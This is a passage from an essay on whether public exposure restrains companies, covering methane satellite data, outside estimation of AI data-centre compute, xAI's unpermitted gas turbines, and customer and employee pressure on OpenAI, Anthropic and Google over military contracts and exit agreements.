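MARS sends its warnings directly to people who can act, and most of the public never hears of them. UNEP publishes methane data on an open platform and discloses whether alerts were answered, but an operator's customers would have to look for this information. The low response rates therefore mostly reflect how recipients respond to private warnings. Among Chinese factories, private complaints reduced violations much less than public ones did.

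In May 2026 UNEP published a list of the world's fifty largest methane sources, reasoning that a publicly identified source becomes "harder to ignore". Twelve were waste sites. UNEP could test whether being listed leads to repairs by comparing the fifty sites with those that just missed the list. To compare companies with states, it would also need to record who owned each site.

### What happened when the rule disappeared

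A test of the opposite kind came on 13 August 2020, when the US Environmental Protection Agency, under President Trump, dropped federal requirements that oil and gas companies find and repair methane leaks. The European satellite instrument TROPOMI was already measuring methane around the world every day, and it continued to do so.

Du, Ru and Almond (2024), in *Rapid Increases in Methane Concentrations Following August 2020 Suspension*, studied the effect with a difference-in-differences design. Simply comparing readings before and after the date would mislead, because methane over these sites is higher late in the year anyway. So they took the change after 13 August 2020 and subtracted the change after the same date in 2019, when the rule was in force. In their simplest calculation, readings over areas with oil and gas equipment rose by 14.7 parts per billion in 2019 and by 19.7 in 2020:

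19.7 − 14.7 = 5.0 parts per billion.

They attribute those 5 parts per billion, about a quarter of the usual variation in the readings, to the end of the rule. This assumes that methane levels would otherwise have followed the same course in both years, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Anything else that raised methane across the country that autumn would look like an effect of the rule.

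Their other comparison deals with much of this problem by setting very large releases from oil and gas sites against those from coal mines, where no rule had been removed. The two industries had similar numbers of these releases before August 2020, and afterwards oil and gas had more. The smallest estimate is 0.11 extra releases a day against an average of 0.09, an increase of 124%. The exact percentage is uncertain because these events are rare, roughly one every eleven days in each industry. But it is hard to see why the pandemic would have increased releases at oil and gas sites and not at coal mines.

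Emissions in companies' own reports to the government also rose, by about 15% relative to other industries. Inspections of oil and gas sites fell at the same time, by about a quarter of their average frequency, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the rule from the effect of fewer inspections. This hardly matters for the question of exposure, because in either case enforcement weakened while satellite monitoring continued, and emissions rose within months.

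The industry had long argued that it needed no rule because it already wanted to sell its gas. Du and colleagues found no sign that investors expected higher profits from the change, which suggests that the companies saved little by checking less. Even a small saving was apparently enough to make them cut back on checks once they faced no penalty for doing so.

Still, being visible to a satellite is very different from being named in a newspaper. Each reading covered a square about 11 kilometres a side, which may contain many wells and several owners, and researchers did not publish data on individual large releases until 2022. In August 2020, an operator had little reason to expect a customer or reporter to link a particular plume to it. The study is therefore strong evidence that observation alone does not restrain companies, but much weaker evidence about the effect of publicity that identifies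 them.

ExxonMobil, Shell and BP had opposed abolishing the rule. They have brands to protect, but they may also have preferred a rule that bound their smaller competitors. Du and colleagues did not compare leaks at these companies' sites with leaks elsewhere, so their study does not show whether the three companies kept checking their pipes.

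## What outsiders can see of AI computing sites, and what followed when they showed it

After Washington dropped its methane rule, satellites kept measuring the gas, but companies leaked more of it. AI data centres are easier to watch than gas wells. They are enormous and can't be moved, and the biggest take at least a year to build. Since November 2025, the research institute Epoch AI has published a free database of large AI data centres that estimates their power, chips and cost, which owners often don't disclose.

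### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute's staff find a site and work out what is inside. Most leads come from news reports, company announcements, social media and earlier searches. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

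From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse except for the equipment around it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful for estimates, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling units have to remove.

The staff then go through these steps:

1. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans, for which they need images with pixels no more than about 30 centimetres across.
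2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The formula comes from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They add up the units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the servers and the network that connects them.
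4. They multiply the IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole site including cooling.
5. They infer the type of chip from what the company is thought to have bought about three months earlier. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, with its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.
6. They estimate the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities.

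A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicts 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from these. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits also provide details that the images lack. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the owner, the address and any planned buildings. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the staff had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

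### How far to trust the numbers

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that means about an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 215 and 420 MW. The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its operator runs it. Its predictions have been between 77% and 118% of other reference values, but the staff adjusted the model using those same values, so it may be less accurate at other sites.

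Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. The staff first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The database started with 13 American sites, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put at about 15% of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. A year later the database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that these sites held 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is unknown and has to be inferred from estimates of chip sales.

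Small sites are the most likely to be missing. Those under 100 MW rarely make the news but could add up to a lot of computing. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. The staff also leave out most sites that opened before 2024.

Coverage of China is thin. Most of the sites Epoch AI lists are American. It accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the list, but its summary of foreign sites names two in Malaysia and none in China. Satellites can photograph Chinese data centres well enough, but analysts often lack the permits and company statements needed to identify which building to look at and who uses it. Chinese substations are also often hidden under a roof. An American developer under pressure to slow down can therefore reply, with some justification, that the public knows far less about its Chinese rivals' capacity than about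 its own.

### What images add to permits and press releases

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite images of a data centre site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study illustrates the method more than it tests it.

The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from less than three weeks earlier shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was still nearing completion that August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", or wanted to appear further along than it was. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter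 of 2025, but the April announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase alone. As far as the study shows, nobody had exposed the first date as unrealistic by then, and the company seems to have corrected it because construction was late.

The second site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, one of which was 150 MW. The images showed a third substation about the same size as that one, and the analyst inferred that it would supply about as much power. The utility's announcement confirmed this. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

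The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are better for tracking a site's construction than its operation, when little changes outside except the cars. Images are also poor at finding a site that nobody has mentioned. A repeat of the Ajman study with American images might also run into the restrictions that Planet Labs placed on pictures of the Gulf in 2026.

### From megawatts to a training run

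Suppose that an analyst estimates a site's IT power at 300 MW, and that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network:

300,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 214,000 chips.

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, training uses 40% of that on average, and the run lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is

214,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

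If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the answer lies between about 3.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷, but another input may be even less certain than power.

Colossus 1 provides a rough check on the 1.4 kilowatts. Its 300 MW and 200,000 chips come to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Removing cooling with Epoch's usual multiplier leaves about 1.1 kilowatts, so 1.4 may be a little high. It may also be right, because the site had gas turbines as well as grid power and so may have used more than 300 MW.

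The figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is more doubtful. It roughly matches the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which the same chip processes about twice as fast. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, gets the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from 946 MW. At that ratio, a 300 MW site would match about 353,000 H100s.

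| Assumption changed | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the power | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Double the power | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| The 300 MW includes cooling (multiplier of 1.4) | 4.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit arithmetic on H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic on chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

The 40% and the 90 days are conventional guesses that outsiders cannot check for a particular run. Halving either would halve every figure in the table.

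This uncertainty hardly matters for the legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. On the original assumptions, the site would pass the European threshold in about 32 hours and the Californian one in two weeks. Even with half the power, it would pass the Californian threshold in less than a month. The estimate is therefore good enough to show that a site could train a model covered by these laws. It is much less useful for enforcing a ceiling, such as a ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations, because the plausible estimates fall on both sides of that limit.

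### What stays indoors

All of this describes what a site could do in 90 days if its owner used every chip for one purpose. The owner might instead have trained five smaller models, answered customers' questions, or left half the building idle while waiting for parts. Outsiders would need other data to find out what the owner did, and most of that data belongs to the company.

| Question | Best evidence from outside | Data that would answer it |
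|---|---|---|
| Did a training run take place? | Heat from the building, which shows that it is in use | Hourly electricity readings together with dated records of each computing job |
| Were the chips training a model or serving users? | Weak hints from how power use varies through the day | Job records or logs from the chips, which an inspector can check |
| Who was using them? | Press reports and company announcements | Rental contracts |
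| What can the model do? | Tests after its release | Outside testers' access to the unreleased model |
| What precautions did the company take? | Its published policies | Access logs, internal test results and interviews with staff |

Thermal images can help with the first question. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres apart, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to pick up warm roofs and substations. But a data centre is warm whatever its chips are computing. Steady power use might suggest training, since demand from users tends to rise and fall over the day, but an operator that fills its quiet hours with other work would show much the same pattern.

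The name on a data center may not show who uses its computing capacity. According to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026), xAI agreed in May 2026 to give Anthropic access to 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1, equal to the site's published capacity.

The last two questions matter most for safety, and no sensor outside the building can help answer them. At Natanz, inspectors filled such gaps. AI data centres have no equivalent inspectors, though some laws now require developers to publish safety information. Future inspectors could use satellite images to decide which buildings to visit.

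### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Outsiders have tested the effect of such images once, on xAI's use of gas turbines, which are visible from the air. When xAI announced Colossus 1 in June 2024, it gave few details about how it would power the site. It soon began installing the turbines, and neighbours noticed them before anyone photographed them from above.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a group of lawyers that represents residents, asked the county health department that August for any permits, but the department had none. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives a dated account of what followed. SELC is xAI's opponent in court, but other sources support most of the main events in its account. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April SELC commissioned photographs from a small aircraft, and they showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis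 said that only 15 were running, so SELC sent up a plane with a thermal camera, which showed on 24 April that more than 30 were hot.

A public hearing the next day drew hundreds of people, and every speaker opposed the permit. On 17 June SELC sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP. The federal Clean Air Act requires this notice 60 days before a private lawsuit. The company then removed the turbines for which it had not sought a permit. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that it removed 20. On 2 July the county approved the permit for the other 15. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

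The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a case in which public complaints based on overhead images succeeded. It also says xAI was offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the county's answer to the records request that August.

### Sixty-nine turbines in Southaven

Two weeks after the county approved the Memphis permit, an affiliate of xAI bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026) reports that xAI officials had said they planned on "copying and pasting" their approach. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that it could run turbines there for up to a year without an air permit because they were on trailers and therefore counted as temporary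 and mobile.

Residents complained about the noise in November 2025. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its position that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, reporters flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 unpermitted turbines running, out of 27. A former head of air enforcement at the EPA said the images showed a violation of the law. The state regulator replied that the EPA's rule had not changed the exemption under Mississippi law.

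In February the NAACP sent another notice of intent to sue. This time xAI added six turbines, among the largest on the site, for a total of 33, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. In March the state approved a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines. The NAACP sued in April over the unpermitted ones. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* lists the group's demands, including an order to stop running them, pollution controls and a penalty for every day of violation.

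The number of xAI's gas turbines kept rising during the lawsuit. Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines, so It Naturally Added More* reported 46 in May. By July there were 57 in Southaven and two more at a location that reporters could not identify, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. Both figures came from emails between the regulator and the company's consultants. SELC had obtained the first set, and Reuters got the second through a public records request. By then the company had publicly acknowledged only the 27 turbines it was running in January.

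On 30 July the company, renamed SpaceXAI after Musk's SpaceX bought it, announced an agreement with the state regulator to remove all the temporary turbines, which now numbered 69. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, removal would start in August 2026 and finish by July 2027, as a permitted 1.2-gigawatt power plant took over.

### Where the dispute stood at the end of November 2026

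xAI has been losing in court, though no judge has yet ordered it to turn anything off. The Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the court to dismiss it, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but refused the dismissal on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean-air plan, which removes the company's main defence. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an immediate shutdown. The government asked the court for permission to appeal on 30 November, according to Setty's *Feds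 Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

The state regulator has continued to side with the company over the turbines. It told reporters that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling did not bind it (Mississippi Today, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). It had already allowed the company to run some of the temporary turbines five months past the usual year because the permanent ones were late. The state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

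Days later, Myers reported in *Study* on a new estimate by researchers using a NASA air-quality satellite. They calculated that the plant had released about 19 times as much nitrogen oxide since February as the state permit anticipated. The permit covers the permanent turbines, so part of the gap presumably comes from the dozens of machines it never covered.

The regulator was stricter about water. In August it cited the company for starting construction on about 30 acres without the permits that protect streams from runoff. The company told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion cost of the data centre planned there. Inspectors thought work had begun around the start of 2026, but the agency says it learned of this at a meeting with the company in July. Free satellite images can show cleared land of that size within days, but someone has to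 look at them and know which permits to check.

### Photographs, lawyers and electricity

In Memphis, xAI removed turbines after the legal notice, which came some ten weeks after the first photographs. The thermal images show that it was still running more than 30 turbines after those photographs appeared. This favours the lawyers' account over the Federation's, but the lawyers have an interest in crediting their letter, and the sequence alone can't rule out that residents' anger and the pending permit contributed along with the notice.

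xAI may also have given up turbines that it was about to stop needing. The Memphis utility said in May 2025 that it was already supplying Colossus 1 with 150 MW and would supply another 150 MW in the autumn. In the decision model, V, the value of continuing, was therefore falling for every turbine beyond the 15 that xAI wanted to keep.

Southaven makes this explanation more plausible. The company, the lawyers, the kind of evidence and the legal notice were the same as in Memphis, yet the number of turbines rose from 27 to 69. However, Colossus 2 needed about three times as much power as Colossus 1, and the permanent plant did not exist yet, so turning off the turbines would have meant turning off a large part of the data centre. Friendlier regulators don't obviously account for the difference, because the Memphis authorities had also claimed that temporary turbines needed no permit. The Justice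 Department's support came only in June, after xAI had already ignored the notice and added turbines.

The agreed timetable also lets xAI remove the temporary turbines as the new plant replaces them, and when the plant fell behind schedule, the regulator extended the deadline for some of them. The lawsuit and the publicity may have turned a vague intention into a fixed deadline, which helps the neighbours somewhat, but they have not so far made xAI go without electricity it wanted.

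The images still mattered in Memphis. Within two weeks they disproved what the mayor had said, and they gave the lawyers facts to put in a legal notice. They made the conduct visible and tied it to a named company, but the legal pressure came from the Clean Air Act. The images mattered less in Southaven, where documents revealed most of the increase. Counting turbines from the air required someone to pay for a flight, whereas the regulator's emails listed the machines as the company installed them.

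Both sites belong to xAI, whose owner is unusually willing to fight, so they can't show how AI developers respond in general. A developer that sells itself as responsible might have given way sooner. But xAI's conduct resembles the weapons cases more than one would expect of a company with customers. It partly complied at a site where it could do so without serious disruption, expanded the same activity elsewhere, and found a government willing to defend it on national security grounds.

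### What neighbours have managed to stop

Residents have more leverage before a data centre is built, when a council can still refuse it land, water or rezoning. In July 2025 a local news site in Tucson, Arizona, used a county document to identify Amazon's cloud business as the company behind Project Blue, a secretive development. Residents who were already worried about its water and electricity use packed public meetings, and in August the city council voted unanimously against the project. The developer then pursued it outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use less water. In October Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback, and said it would look for another in the area.

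Both projects changed in ways that outsiders could check, and in both cases the company or the developer kept looking for somewhere to build. As with boycotts, successes attract most of the attention, so it is hard to say how common they are. It is also hard to identify causes from satellite images. They show that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site paused in January 2025, but not whether the reason was local opposition, a late delivery or a change of plan.

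State governments have also restricted data centres. Texas halted emissions permits for them in September 2026 while its grid operator gathered information about their effects on local communities. The state resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and UA.News' *SpaceX likely gets first Texas data center permit* reports that the first approval probably went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. New York has adopted a moratorium on new data centres and other places are considering limits, according to a Russian technology site's *Суд разрешил продолжить иск против xAI из-за 35 газовых турбин дата-центра Colossus* (2026). A moratorium binds every developer in the state, but its effect on total computing depends on how easily they can build in another state.

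Residents complain mostly about noise, air quality and costs. In Southaven, they told Floodlight that the noise was constant and that ten schools were within two miles of the turbines. Krystal Polk, who has asthma, had emptied the house her family had owned for generations. She had not known that xAI was coming until black fences went up across the street. People in Memphis also objected to the secrecy itself, since officials there had negotiated with the company in private for months.

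Companies and councils can address many of these complaints with money. Memphis set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods nearest its sites, and Mississippi Today has reported that the company offered to buy homes near the Southaven data centres. Companies can address other complaints with quieter machines, cleaner exhaust or a site in a different town. None of these remedies requires a developer to change what it trains or how carefully it tests the result, and neighbours who get all of them have no reason to ask for more.

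## AI companies under pressure from customers and employees

Customers and employees of an AI developer are better placed than people who live beside a data centre to object to what the company does with its models. Both groups objected in the last days of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. Within three days the company agreed to change part of the contract.

OpenAI had itself announced the deal, so strictly speaking, the pressure did not begin with exposure. But the company claimed its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and critics found gaps in the published wording.

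### From Friday to Monday

The dispute began with Anthropic, which held a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later claimed in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it had then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

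On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on Thursday. On Friday, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal with the Defense Department. A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected.

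On Saturday OpenAI published a defence of the agreement and part of its text. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% that day from the day before, according to figures from the market research company Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026). US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and the app reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time.

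On Monday 2 March Altman told his staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had already approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, to rework it. By that evening the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### How many people left

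A rise of 295% means that nearly four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. But the published figures are only percentages, so they can't support Ekpotu's claim that OpenAI lost millions of customers in a weekend because of the contract. And people who delete the app may still pay for a subscription or use the website.

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran that same Saturday, and SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* treats the uninstalls as a sign that the war was unpopular. Some users may well have been reacting to the war as much as to the contract. But the war can't explain Friday's jump in Claude's downloads, and OpenAI didn't announce its deal until late that day. Anthropic's refusal seems to have attracted users by itself.

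QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, said that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription, signing up on its website or just sharing a boycott message, as Farrant explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. It later claimed 2.5 million "engagements". Nobody outside the campaign appears to have verified either number. OpenAI had claimed 800 million weekly users the previous October, so even if all 1.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT, it would have lost less than 0.2% of its users. It could have lost a larger share of its revenue, since most users pay nothing.

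It is also unclear how many users came back, because Sensor Tower's published figures stop after the weekend. Any lasting losses did not stop OpenAI from doing military work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved AI tools for unclassified tasks on 31 August.

Altman gave way before he could have known whether the departures would last. In the decision model, he was responding to an expected loss, and his own staff were part of it. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that he didn't think "this deal was worth it". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also describes chalk graffiti on the pavement outside the company's offices. Customers and staff protested on the same days, so we can't tell from the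 timing which group mattered more.

### What the new wording covered

The table compares the text in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) with the terms that the company announced on Monday.

| Subject | Text published on 28 February | Terms announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
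| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban on surveillance applies |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | They would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | No change |

The addition about purchased data was a real improvement. American companies sell records of where people go, what they read online and how they spend their money. Axios points out that a ban covering only "private information" would have left these records available. Anthropic had reportedly sought a similar guarantee, and its insistence helped end its own talks.

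The new text also has limits. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves it open to dispute whether the ban covers data that the military collects by accident. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the text a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. OpenAI answered that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

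In July OpenAI published national security principles that repeated its bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But outsiders can't see how the military uses a model on a classified network. Some staff and independent analysts had wanted outside lawyers to read the whole contract.

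In September, documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit showed that the Pentagon had wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the contract language is disputed. The request does not prove that OpenAI supplied such a tool, but it suggests that the military and the company wanted different things from the safeguards, which OpenAI says it fully controls.

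Two explanations are consistent with an amendment that changed the surveillance terms but not the weapons terms. One is customer pressure. American users could imagine the government watching them, whereas the people an autonomous weapon might kill mostly live abroad and can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription. The share-price studies found the same pattern, with companies losing reputation over harm to customers but hardly at all over harm to strangers. The other explanation is that the surveillance terms were easier for the Pentagon to accept. It insisted that it had never planned to spy on Americans, so it could sign a promise not to, while a stricter limit on weapons might have constrained something it wanted to do.

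OpenAI gave up very little by making the concession. It kept the contract, and the Pentagon, which was expelling Anthropic, had its own reasons to keep OpenAI.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

On 4 March Hegseth notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

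Anthropic won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the narrower law. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and had wanted "to make a public example" of it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, made under a law that covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had in mind sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

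The second designation was still in force at the end of November 2026. According to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), also thinks a different outcome is more likely than usual. Meanwhile, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain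 risk, in an interview that Freedom Bunker reproduces in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it has a reason to give a high figure while it is in court. It still raised $81.3 billion from investors on 19 November, the day before Michael's interview, in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as the largest share offering ever. The military also kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran.

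A company can therefore defy a government that has a lot of leverage over it and still prosper, at least if it has many other customers. Anthropic had also marketed itself as the careful developer, so giving up its last two restrictions would have damaged the image that distinguished it from OpenAI. Its refusal made OpenAI easier to punish, because anyone angry about the contract could switch in a few minutes, at little cost, to a similar product from a company that had just turned down the same terms.

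### Google's drone contract

Employees had forced a larger concession from Google eight years earlier. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter by early April asking Google to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

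Google had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of its parent company's revenue the year before. Leaked emails showed that executives had hoped it would grow to perhaps $250 million a year, so they also gave up some expected growth. The employees could easily find other work, because Google's competitors were hiring AI researchers at very high salaries.

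Unlike OpenAI in 2026, Google gave up the contract itself. The protest changed who worked on Maven but did not end the project, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google kept its 2018 weapons pledge for six years and eight months, then removed it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and a colleague argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Employees had less power by then. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over protests against Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that it shared with Amazon. Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to the two companies, far more than Maven's stated value. The pledge was Google's own policy, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Removing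 it did Google little harm once competitors were also selling AI to the military.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI conceded more fully in a dispute over its former staff. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth.

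Altman replied the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. On 22 May Vox published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel shares. On 23 May, six days after the first report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

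There is no sign that OpenAI has brought the provision back. It gave up a threat that, by its own account, it had never carried out. Keeping the threat would have hurt its relations with staff and its recruiting, because any employee might one day leave and anyone it wanted to hire could read the reports. A competitor could offer the same person a job without such a clause.

The change also mattered outside the company because former employees could now say what they knew. That July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his shares after the exposure, whereas Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu.

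### When the staff sided with the chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used their bargaining power against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Late on Tuesday the company announced a deal for his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

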